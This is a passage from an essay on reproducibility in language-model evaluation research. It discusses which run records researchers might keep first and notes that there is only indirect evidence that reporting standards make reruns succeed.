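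The larger burden is on researchers' time. The International Network acknowledges that small testing groups may not be able to do everything, but doesn't say which items they should prioritise. It is reasonable to start with the raw outputs, the date and the exact model version, because nobody can recover them later. The finished prompts and scoring scripts should come next, because they are small and readers cannot reliably reconstruct them. Details such as the GPU driver can come last unless the paper makes a claim about identical text. Verma advises creating the record before the run starts, since a record written afterwards may omit the setting that changed the score.

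Verma's book comes with no code or run records, so readers cannot look up why two of its GSM8K experiments gave different results at the same output limit.

There is no direct evidence that adopting any of these standards makes results easier to reproduce. Biderman and colleagues drew on their experience of running evaluations, and Verma drew on experiments that show how much individual settings matter. Baltes and colleagues developed their guidelines through regular discussions among 22 researchers and reviews by outside experts. They also cite a survey by Korn and colleagues, in which 105 members of conference programme committees rated many of the same items as essential. The survey shows that reviewers want this information, but it did not measure whether having it makes reruns more likely to succeed.

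The indirect evidence is more encouraging. Gundersen and colleagues had much more success reproducing papers that shared both code and data than papers that shared only data, and people found many of the faults in this field because they could read the prompts, outputs or scripts. A direct test could have AI agents rerun the same study with and without a complete record, adapting the design that Alizadeh and colleagues used for a paper's text.
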